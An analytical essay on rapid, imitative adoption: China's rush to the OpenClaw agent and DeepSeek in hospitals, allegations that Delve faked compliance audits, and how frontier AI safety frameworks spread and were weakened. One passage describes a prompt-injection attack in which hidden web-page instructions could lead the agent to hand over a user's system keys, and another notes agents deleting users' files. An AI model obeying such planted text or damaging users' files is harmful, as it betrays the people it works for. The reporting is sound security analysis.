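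City districts also offered subsidies. On 7 March, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published a draft plan that offered companies up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million). Two days later, a district in Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan. In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) counted six districts that published draft packages within a week and found their policy tools nearly identical.

The later districts could not have learned from Longgang's results, because its plan was still a draft. They may have copied its offer to avoid losing start-ups to Longgang, much as European firms invested more in AI when they expected domestic competitors to do so. All six may also have been responding to the central government's AI Plus programme, which urges every sector of the economy to adopt AI.

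Public bodies also promoted the software in other ways. The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* reports that thousands of people attended an OpenClaw training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission. The city's official website, Shenzhen Government Online, describes a version for civil servants nicknamed "Government Lobster". On the same page, a representative of the supplier says that government departments across the country are seeking its products. Readers may give this seller's statement about demand more weight because it appears on a government website.

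### The warnings and the March notices

On 10 March, China's national computer emergency team described OpenClaw's default security settings as "extremely fragile". Jiang Chenglong (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* that, according to the team, an attacker who got in could easily take full control of the system. Researchers had already disclosed several serious vulnerabilities. An attacker could also hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that read the page might hand over the keys to its user's system.

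The next day, a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published a list of six things to do and six to avoid. It advised companies to test the agent's security thoroughly before deployment, give it as few permissions as possible and keep unapproved agents off internal networks (Huanqiu, *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!*).

Some organizations received stricter instructions. A Bloomberg story carried by the Taipei Times (2026) reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. Some notices banned certain employees from installing it on office computers, or on personal phones connected to the company's network. Others only required approval before use. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and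 because the notices differed, it is misleading to describe them as a single national ban.

The central government remained open to AI agents in general. In early May, three national agencies published a policy that encouraged their safe use and described 19 kinds of application, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in the Taipei Times that local governments were offering incentives for OpenClaw while Beijing urged caution. Local and central governments have different interests because a district that attracts a start-up gains jobs and investment, while a leak from a national bank would harm people far beyond the district.

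### What happened to OpenClaw afterwards

At the end of January 2026, the United States had the most visible OpenClaw installations, followed by China, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, an internet scan by the security company Censys. By mid-March, China was well ahead, with 85,000 active installations to 48,900 in the United States, according to another security company's count cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. By September the United States was ahead again, and a Chinese technology publication had called the craze a "relic of the past", according to Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026).

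Semafor attributes the decline largely to the difficulty of using the software and the cost of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. The program was free, but users paid for tokens as they ran it, and an agent can use five to thirty times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot uses in a conversation.

The notices can't explain most of this decline, because they applied to state bodies and the craze spread well beyond them. China's large lead in mid-March also came after the first notices. Some users had given up before the notices could have had much effect. City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026) reported on 11 March that, less than a week after OpenClaw went viral, people were advertising home visits to remove it for 299 yuan. The notices may have worked well inside banks and ministries, but there seems to be no published count of how many of these institutions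 used OpenClaw before or after.

The installation counts also have limits. A scan like Censys's finds only agents that are visible from the public internet, and the ministry had advised users to limit that exposure. Someone who followed the advice could drop out of the count while still using OpenClaw. Others may have switched to rival agents from Tencent and Alibaba, which would reduce the number of OpenClaw users but not the overall use of agents.

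Still, OpenClaw's users could learn quickly from their own experience. They noticed when an agent deleted their files, and they saw what it cost. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion from DeepSeek may never find out, especially if the patient goes to another hospital or would have been difficult to diagnose anyway. Users are therefore likely to correct a mistaken rush to adopt a tool much faster when the harm falls on them and is easy to see.

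### Why so many adopted so quickly

Hospitals that installed DeepSeek in the first month can't have learned much from their peers' results, since those peers had only just started using it. They could still have learned from their peers' choices, and a hospital might reasonably have assumed that a famous one had tested the model. But The Wire China reports that companies selling medical AI often provide it free to leading hospitals, then present those hospitals as clients to others that will have to pay. A leading hospital's name on a client list may therefore show only that it accepted a free product.

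Low cost and open weights, which let anyone download the trained model, are a good explanation for the timing. Before 2025, high prices, restrictive licences and the need for expensive equipment had kept many hospitals from using language models. DeepSeek reduced all these obstacles for every hospital at once, so dozens might have adopted it in the same month without looking at what the others did, which would be spurious herding. But cost alone doesn't explain why buyers would announce a system before it worked, or buy a machine and make little use of it.

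Political encouragement fits that behaviour better. In 2024, the National Health Commission published more than 80 possible uses for AI in healthcare, and later guidelines aimed for all primary care to use AI diagnostic tools by 2030. A public hospital that announced a DeepSeek system could show it was following national policy, whether or not its doctors used it. This is a mild form of coercive pressure, since the hospital faces no penalty for not adopting AI but may expect approval if it does.

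Fear of seeming behind probably contributed too. Jiang and colleagues suggest that social media put hospitals under pressure to adopt DeepSeek quickly to avoid looking technologically backward. Thorbecke thought that much of the excitement about OpenClaw was "pure fear of missing out". Steinberger said that people might be fired for using OpenClaw at some American companies and for not using it at many Chinese ones. If that is true of even a few Chinese companies, their employees have a strong reason to install the program whatever they think of it.

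These are all outsiders' judgments. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of Chinese hospital directors why they adopted DeepSeek, and several of the motives would have led to the same announcements. Most plausibly, low cost made rapid adoption possible, while official encouragement and the fear of seeming behind made hospitals and state bodies unwilling to wait for tests. Curiosity alone may explain why private users tried OpenClaw, since they could remove it a week later.

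### Stopping use and changing minds

An order can end the use of a product without changing what anyone believes about it. Suppose a bank has seen many other companies install an AI agent and estimates a 75% chance that it is safe enough. Its regulator then tells it to remove the agent. If the bank thinks the regulator found a serious flaw, it will lower its estimate. If it thinks the regulator dislikes all unfamiliar software, it will keep its estimate at 75% and may install a similar agent from another company as soon as the rules allow. If the regulator had published the flaw and explained how to look for it, the bank and companies that the order did not cover could have checked the second agent for it.

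Orders also make it harder to tell from adoption what organizations concluded about a product. If a dozen Chinese banks don't use OpenClaw, they may all just be following one instruction, whatever their own tests found. If that instruction was mistaken, none of them will find out by using the product.

But an order can work where evidence would not. If a manager installs an agent only because she is afraid of looking backward, a ban removes that fear, since nobody will fault her for lacking a forbidden tool. An order also takes effect faster than research can. The research on DeepSeek was still mostly weak ten months after hospitals began installing it, and a bank cannot wait that long to learn whether an agent with access to its internal network is leaking data. When a failure would harm people who had no say in the decision, there is a good case for stopping use first and testing afterwards.

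The Chinese authorities used both methods for OpenClaw. The emergency team gave reasons that any user could consider, while the notices restricted use in places where a mistake would do serious harm. The notices that required prior approval fell between the two. If the approving office tests the agent, it produces evidence that would not otherwise exist, but other organizations benefit only if the office publishes its findings.

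Jiang and colleagues recommend a similar combination for hospitals. They want governments to require public disclosure of how developers and hospitals train and test their models, and to have independent third parties verify it. Under such a rule, a hospital with supporting evidence could still install DeepSeek within a month, and the next hospital could see that evidence as well as the decision.

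## The Delve allegations and compliance certificates

The disclosure rule Jiang and colleagues propose for Chinese hospitals would rely on independent third parties to verify what developers and hospitals publish. Companies that buy software already rely on similar checks. Few can inspect every supplier's security, so they ask for a report or certificate from an outside auditor. In March 2026, an anonymous former customer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain these documents, of faking the checks behind hundreds of them. Delve denies the accusation.

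### What the certificates cover

Business customers in the United States usually ask for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these reports, and only a licensed accounting firm may issue one. The auditor examines a company's controls, safeguards such as cutting off a departing employee's access. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period of months. Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says a Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee".

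ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To earn a certificate, a company must show an independent auditor that it has a working system for identifying and addressing security risks. ISO 42001, published in 2023, takes the same approach to AI. It requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and possible effects on people, and keep reviewing how it manages them.

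Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines.

| Document | What the auditor might check |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | Whether only authorized staff could read patients' messages over the past six months |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the company regularly reviews the risk of a leak and acts on what it finds |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Whether the company has a procedure for assessing the harm a wrong answer could do |

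None of these auditors has to measure how often the chatbot recommends the wrong dose. The company could hold all three documents and still sell a dangerous product, much as certified chemical companies could have good procedures without making the air cleaner.

### From evidence to the buyer's customers

A SOC 2 audit begins with the company's own description of its system and controls. The auditor then chooses the tests, examines the evidence and writes the conclusions. For example, if the company says it cuts off employees' access within a day of their leaving, the auditor might pick ten former employees and check when their accounts were closed.

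The company gives the finished report to prospective buyers, usually in confidence, and advertises it on a public "trust page". A buyer that accepts the report may assure its own customers that it vets all its suppliers. Those customers are relying on account records that they have never seen, and the buyer probably hasn't either.

Delve's software collects evidence and supplies template policies before the audit. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded the company in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. Investors later valued it at $300 million, and it says it has more than 1,700 customers.

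Audit firms in the AICPA's peer review programme must have other accountants review their work once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Buyers could check too, but Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing teams that demand a SOC 2 report and check nothing further.

### The allegations

In December 2025, an anonymous email warned a few hundred Delve customers that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. The following March, a customer using the pseudonym DeepDelver analysed the leaked drafts in *Delve* (2026). DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, gave customers fabricated evidence and sent more than 99% of them to two audit firms that signed without checking.

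The leak contained 494 draft SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them included the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. This is good evidence of a shared template, but it doesn't show that the 493 reports were nearly identical throughout.

The 259 Type II drafts are more troubling. DeepDelver found the same tests and conclusions in all of them, including a sentence with the same missing word. Every draft stated that certain controls could not be tested because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the drafts, for instance, no company had lost a customer during its audit period. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers, independently of the others, the chance that all 259 would do so is about two in a million. If each had a 99% chance, it is about 7%.

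Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the customer had described its business. One draft, apparently from a test of the software, included an independent auditor's report for a company whose name had been entered as "g".

Drafts can't show what the auditors did afterwards. DeepDelver compared several drafts with the final versions and reports that the only change was a digital signature. An auditor could test everything and agree with every word of a draft, but that is hard to believe for the conclusions about lost customers. The audit firms' records of what they examined would be much better evidence.

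DeepDelver also describes being a Delve customer. The platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, and the writer's employer accepted them, along with policies it knew were inaccurate. When buyers sent security questionnaires, Delve's AI answered about 70% of the questions, partly from those policies, and the employer passed on answers it knew were false. This admission makes the account somewhat more believable because it reflects badly on the accuser, but the writer remains anonymous.

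### Delve's denial

Delve says in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue audit reports. It says it gives customers a draft to edit, and licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve describes the pre-filled minutes and policies as starting points that customers must correct. It also argues that reports naturally resemble one another because most companies adopt a fixed set of controls based on the same standards.

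That argument explains why reports would list the same controls, and perhaps the same tests, but it is a weaker explanation for identical results. Honest auditors may all check whether a company deleted the data of departing customers, but their results should sometimes differ, because only some companies will have lost a customer.

In December, Kaushik told customers that human error had made the document public. In April, he said in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. Both accounts may be true, because an attacker could have copied a file that an employee had left public. But how the drafts got out is irrelevant to whether anybody tested the controls.

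In the April statement, Kaushik also apologized, writing that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. He said it was removing some audit firms from its network and halting any automation that interacted with audits. Delve had already offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. A falsely accused company might take the same measures to keep its customers, so they are not admissions of fraud.

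### Investors, accountants and courts

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, asked it to leave. Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, cited a breakdown of trust, according to Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Kocalar called the departure "parting ways". Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in Delve, took down an article explaining why it had invested, according to Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026).

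The AICPA announced it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name. It promised to act against members who had not followed professional standards, and to help state regulators deal with unlicensed firms.

The AICPA also changed its advice to the accountants who review other firms' work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewing a single SOC 2 audit is often not enough. Where the risk seems high, reviewers may select about five and compare them. If risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures are identical because the firm did not tailor them to each client, the audits do not meet professional standards. The firm may have to revise its procedures or have an outsider review its completed work.

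Delve is also a defendant in a Texas lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. ComplianceHub (2026) reports that the plaintiffs refer to at least 494 fabricated compliance reports. The leak contained 494 SOC 2 drafts, so it seems that all the leaked drafts came to be counted as fabricated reports. Accusations, like assurances, can gain credibility through repetition. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

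None of these steps is a finding that Delve faked reports, and they are not independent confirmations that it did. Y Combinator, the accountants and the plaintiffs' lawyers may have had information of their own, but they all acted after the same anonymous posts appeared.

### Security incidents at a certified company

The Texas lawsuit connects Delve to Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets software use more than 100 AI models through one interface. LiteLLM advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the certification.

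On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM designed to steal passwords and access keys. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM traced the breach to a compromised security scanner that it used when preparing releases. It said the damage was worse because its release system held long-lived passwords and did not restrict the scanner to a specific version. Mercor, which was not a Delve customer, said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

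LiteLLM then sought new certificates with help from Vanta, another compliance company. In September, LiteLLM announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had completed the audit. Six weeks later, on 21 October, attackers got LiteLLM's release system to publish another malicious version. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its security improvements after March had not prevented the second attack.

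The October attack suggests that replacing a disputed audit with an undisputed one was not enough to keep attackers out. But one company's experience, without a comparison group, can't show whether certification lowers the risk of a breach. A popular program like LiteLLM may also attract more attackers than most.

### What twenty checks are worth

A buyer may feel safer knowing that many others have reviewed a supplier, but it should be less reassured if those reviewers could all have made the same mistake.

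Suppose twenty customers each estimate what share of a supplier's controls work. They all rely on the same evidence from the supplier, so any error in it affects every estimate. Each customer also makes mistakes of their own. Suppose the shared error and each customer's own error both have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The total error in each estimate then has a variance of 2, and the correlation (ρ) between any two customers' errors is 0.5.

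Averaging all twenty estimates reduces the variance from individual mistakes to 1/20 but leaves the variance from the shared error at 1, for a total of 1.05. Averaging k fully independent reviews of the same quality would give a variance of 2/k. Setting 2/k equal to 1.05 gives k = 1.9, so the twenty reviews are about as informative as two independent ones.

In general, n checks with correlation ρ are worth

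n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent checks.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Value of 20 checks | Value of 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between checks is 0.5, any number of them is worth at most two independent checks. Adding one reviewer who uses different evidence therefore helps more than adding hundreds who use the same evidence package.

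The formula assumes that all checks are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. If suppliers tend to send flattering evidence, the average will be too optimistic however many people review it. Audit opinions are also closer to pass or fail than to a numerical estimate, so the formula is only a rough guide to their value.

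Errors in different documents about the same supplier can also be correlated. A buyer of software from DeepDelver's employer might have read its policies, audit report and questionnaire answers, and been reassured that they agreed. According to DeepDelver, all three drew heavily on Delve's templates. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the three documents would provide about as much evidence as 1.07 independent checks.

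The formula also assumes that someone checked the controls. If an auditor would have signed a clean report whether or not the controls worked, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and any number of such reports would provide no evidence that the controls work.

### How an unchecked claim gains credibility

The company under audit pays for the audit, and often wants the report to close a sale. A cheap, quick audit with no bad news suits it, so an auditor who finds faults may lose the client to one who doesn't. Buyers bear much of the risk if the audit misses something. DeepDelver says that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, added ISO 27001 and a penetration test, and said that its customers had never failed an audit.

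Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant Blake Oliver gives the example of BF Borgers, an audit firm that US regulators charged with fabricating audit documents behind more than 1,500 company filings. Oliver says inspectors had found problems in 29 of the 30 audits they examined. He thinks it is less clear who is checking when private companies use SOC 2 reports to win contracts.

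Buyers also see too little to notice the problem that DeepDelver alleges. Many see only a badge on a trust page, and DeepDelver says that Delve's pages listed security measures before the customer had done any work. Even a buyer who carefully reads a full report normally has just one, and couldn't tell from it that 258 others had the same conclusions. Only the leak made it possible to compare them. The AICPA's advice to compare about five audits lets reviewers make a similar comparison on a smaller scale.

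Each acceptance then helps persuade the next buyer. DeepDelver had doubts about Delve's methods, but its sales team kept mentioning well-known customers such as the AI company Lovable. DeepDelver's employer concluded that Delve "had to be doing something right" and signed.

Lovable's name was weaker evidence of Delve's quality than it seemed. According to DeepDelver, Lovable's own SOC 2 report came from a more reputable audit firm than the two that handled nearly all of Delve's customers. Like the late hospitals that cited early adopters' quality programmes, a company that followed Lovable to Delve may have received something different under the same name. It is also unclear whether Lovable was still a customer when the allegations appeared. Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it was not, while Inc. lists it among customers that announced they were moving to rivals.

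If the allegations are true, this is a case of assurance laundering that began with fraud, and at least one customer knowingly passed on false claims.

### The case for certificates

Without certificates, each buyer would have to inspect each of its suppliers. Suppose a supplier has 200 customers and a proper security review takes 40 hours. Separate reviews would take 8,000 hours in total, while a single 400-hour audit, plus two hours for each customer to read the report, would take 800. Suppliers also save time. LLM Gateway, a service that connects companies to AI models, tells customers they can read its SOC 2 report instead of spending months exchanging questionnaires.

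A shared audit can also be better than the reviews it replaces. Unlike the private tests in the invoice software example, a good audit report gives every buyer the same detailed evidence, including results from tests that most of them could not have run. But all the buyers then depend on one auditor, so that auditor's independence matters much more than it would if each buyer did its own review.

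SOC 2 includes a criterion on how a company manages its suppliers, and TechInformed notes that an auditor can use it to report failures. LiteLLM's March breach came through a scanner made by another organization, so a thorough auditor might have raised this risk beforehand, although nobody can know whether LiteLLM would have acted on it. A report that lists a few failed controls may therefore be more reassuring than a spotless one, because it suggests that the auditor checked them.

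More direct tests find faults that an audit of procedures could miss. After the March attack, LiteLLM hired the security firm Veria Labs to examine its code. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) also describes fixes for vulnerabilities that independent researchers had reported, including a critical flaw that could let an attacker bypass the login in some configurations.

Buyers can get some of the evidence that a badge leaves out. IANS recommends asking whether the auditor designed its own tests and whether it received conclusions drafted by the compliance platform. Some prospective customers of DeepDelver's employer asked to see the results of its penetration test. The company had never had one, and it lost several deals while trying to satisfy their security reviews.

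## How safety frameworks spread among AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models have no established equivalent of a SOC 2 report for catastrophic risks. Many instead publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by December 2025, and several governments now require such documents. This spread alone doesn't show that frameworks work, because companies could have copied the idea without the parts that would restrain them.

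In most frameworks, the company makes if-then promises. It picks a dangerous capability, sets the level that would call for stronger safeguards (a capability threshold), and tests its models against it. For example, the threshold might be the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Before releasing a model, the company measures how much the model helps with the necessary steps. If the model comes too close to the threshold, the company must use filters to block dangerous answers and must protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company holds the model back.

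### From one policy to twelve

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea of safety frameworks to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and proposed such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic was the first developer to adopt one and had no other developer to copy, so the influence of safety specialists, a form of normative pressure, explains its policy better than imitation does.

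OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Both used the same basic design of thresholds, tests and safeguards as Anthropic's earlier policy, which makes imitation plausible. But the resemblance could also have come from professional influence, since METR offers help to any company that wants to write a policy, or from the three companies' worry about many of the same risks.

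Governments then turned the practice into a public promise. On 21 May 2024, the UK government announced that sixteen companies had agreed to safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish frameworks by a second summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how they would assess risks and when they might not release a model. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined that month, according to MLex (2025). This was mild coercive pressure, because a company that broke its promise risked only embarrassment.

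The deadline clearly affected some companies. xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a draft on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the draft as largely placeholders and notes that a more complete version came six months late. Magic, a small developer of coding models, had published its policy by July 2024, well before it signed anything, so the promise can't explain that policy, and imitation or professional influence is a more likely cause.

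The number of companies with a framework has not risen since December 2025. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still counted twelve in September 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve are among the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments. The other eight have not produced the kind of document they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are IBM, which has only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

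Regulators may know more than the public does about developers' safety frameworks. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for AI models, according to Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code requires developers of the most advanced models to give officials a safety framework, but a company could comply without publishing it.

### What the companies copied

METR compared the twelve policies and found nine common elements, though few appeared in every policy:

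| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for not releasing a model | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

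The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements, while Cohere's contains four. A company can meet any of the three elements that every policy contains with a fairly general statement. Fewer companies committed to tests that would reveal the worst a model can do, or said when they would stop building it.

The frameworks are also similar in their details. Their most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic set a weapons threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds". OpenAI's threshold refers to novices with a basic relevant background, and G42's refers to someone with only introductory biology experience.

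The frameworks also differ in how they define thresholds. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while most other companies describe theirs in words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes further differences in how often companies test, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and whether they would delete a dangerous model or only pause work on it. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs instead of the usual catastrophic risks. The company may have adapted the practice to its own products, as the early hospitals did with their quality programmes.

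The texts alone don't show how much of this similarity comes from copying. The Seoul commitments specified what signatories should include, and different experts may independently reach the same conclusion about who could misuse a model. But if later companies copied the "basic background" threshold from an earlier one, the three policies reflect only one judgment about where the danger starts.

### How voluntary policies became law

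California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose report led to a narrower law, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "very light-touch" in its analysis. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to publish a safety framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and their models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train (McGuireWoods, 2025).

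These developers must describe their thresholds, safeguards, security, internal governance and use of outside evaluators. They must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also follow what they publish, but they largely choose their own thresholds. New York has since passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and so has Illinois.

The European Union has binding rules for the most advanced models, and its code of practice offers one way to meet them. The rules took effect in August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that enforcement would begin only a year later.

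Legislators drew much of their template for safety frameworks from the companies. SB 53 states that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", in a passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules and cases. The passage identifies inconsistent reporting as a problem but cites no evidence that frameworks reduce risk. A company that cited the law as independent support for its framework would partly be citing the industry's earlier behaviour.

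Legal pressure is the best documented of the three because the companies themselves cite it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements". It sorts risks into cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* lists the same four as the risks that signatories must manage by default.

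Anthropic had published a separate document for SB 53 in December 2025. Gallagher, whose organization, the Midas Project, tracks AI companies' safety policies, calls this document much thinner than Anthropic's main policy. It defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. According to Gallagher, the law holds Anthropic to this vague document and not to its detailed main policy. OpenAI may have copied the two-document approach, or its lawyers may have read the same laws and arrived at it independently.

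Legal requirements can also make companies converge on less demanding rules. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In the 2026 version, it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in the list of changes that it was adjusting the schedule to match regulatory obligations. Both SB 53 and the European code set a minimum of one review a year.

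METR (2025) also made copying easier by releasing a sample framework, with placeholders to fill in, that any company can use without permission. The sample draws mainly on the European code and secondarily on METR's list of common elements. A company that used it would adopt some features because earlier companies had them, and those features would then appear even more common in METR's next comparison. METR says the sample does not necessarily represent its idea of a good framework, and it is unclear how many companies have used it.

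### How the twelve texts score

The number of frameworks is a poor measure of how much they promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving lower marks for wording such as "may consider".

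In the study's March 2026 version, whose figures differ slightly from the first, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33%, and no other company scored above 24%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the highest-scoring practices on every criterion would score 51%.

| Part of the framework | Median company | All leading practices combined |
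|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The gap is widest for governance, which should be the easiest part to copy. Only G42 described a dedicated management committee for AI risk, and only Anthropic had a position resembling an executive risk officer. A lack of information can't easily explain this, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and any developer can read its rivals' policies. Companies seem to have copied the general design of a framework much more readily than arrangements that give somebody the power to object.

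However, the overall gap is weaker evidence of selective copying than it looks. Suppose each of twelve companies met 18% of the criteria, chosen at random, and got no partial credit. The chance that at least one company met a given criterion would be 1 − 0.82¹², or about 91%, so the combined score would be about the same, even though no company had looked at another's text and decided against copying it.

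Against that benchmark, 51% is low, partly because even the best text earned only partial credit on many criteria, and partly because the companies leave out many of the same things. None scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A company that copied all of its peers' best practices would still have these gaps.

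Some low scores may be reasonable, because aviation had decades of accidents to learn from and nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because ambitious promises are less of a burden when a company's models are not very dangerous. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

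A safety framework's score does not measure what the company does. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could have strong practices but a sparse document, or promise a lot and not follow through. A company also earns credit under their criteria for setting a threshold, even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, looks at practices as well as texts. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' own survey answers up to early June. No company got an overall grade above C+. For their safety frameworks in particular, the grades were:

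| Company | Published framework | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | F |
| Mistral | No | F |

xAI's framework earned it only slightly more than Z.ai and Alibaba got without one. The index attributes those two companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation. A published framework is therefore a poor guide to quality in the panel's view, although the four best grades all went to companies that had one.

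Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks are rated the strongest in both the index and the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. But the index's section on frameworks uses the same four headings as the earlier assessment, so both may overlook some of the same things.

### The texts keep changing

A company that copies a rival's framework copies one version of it, which the rival may later revise. Zhu compared commitments across twelve revisions by seven companies. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The commitments affected included Anthropic's promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. The companies also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision.

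For eight of the revisions, the company published some account of what it had changed. Someone who read only those accounts could not have clearly identified 64% of the changes, and the accounts did not mention 30% of the changes at all. They left out or blurred 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind once illustrated its threshold for automated AI research with a doubling of the pace of progress. The next version dropped that figure, while the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its definitions.

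Zhu interprets this pattern as decoupling, because companies say less about what they loosen than about what they add. Zhu does not claim that the companies meant to hide anything, and the people who write such accounts may be more eager to describe new work. The coding also needs checking by someone else, because Claude models did much of it and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Leaving out Anthropic, Claude's developer, lowers the share of weakened commitments only to 67%.

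The number of companies with frameworks stayed at twelve while this happened, so someone tracking only that number would have thought the industry's practice was stable.

### What published frameworks make possible

Even an imperfect framework lets outsiders compare a company's practices with those of others. Because twelve companies had put their governance practices in writing, Stelling and colleagues could show that these practices vary widely. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for signatories that have published nothing. Stelling and colleagues also argue that a specific commitment by one company makes it harder for others to call that commitment impractical.

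Frameworks can also create jobs and routines. In its policy, Anthropic gave a Responsible Scaling Officer authority over training and release decisions and promised staff a way to report violations anonymously. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about each model's capabilities and safeguards before leaders decide what to do. These arrangements could matter even if a company adopted its framework for appearances, because some employees would have the job of checking whether the company follows it. Leaders can still overrule those employees, and the documents do not show how often this happens.

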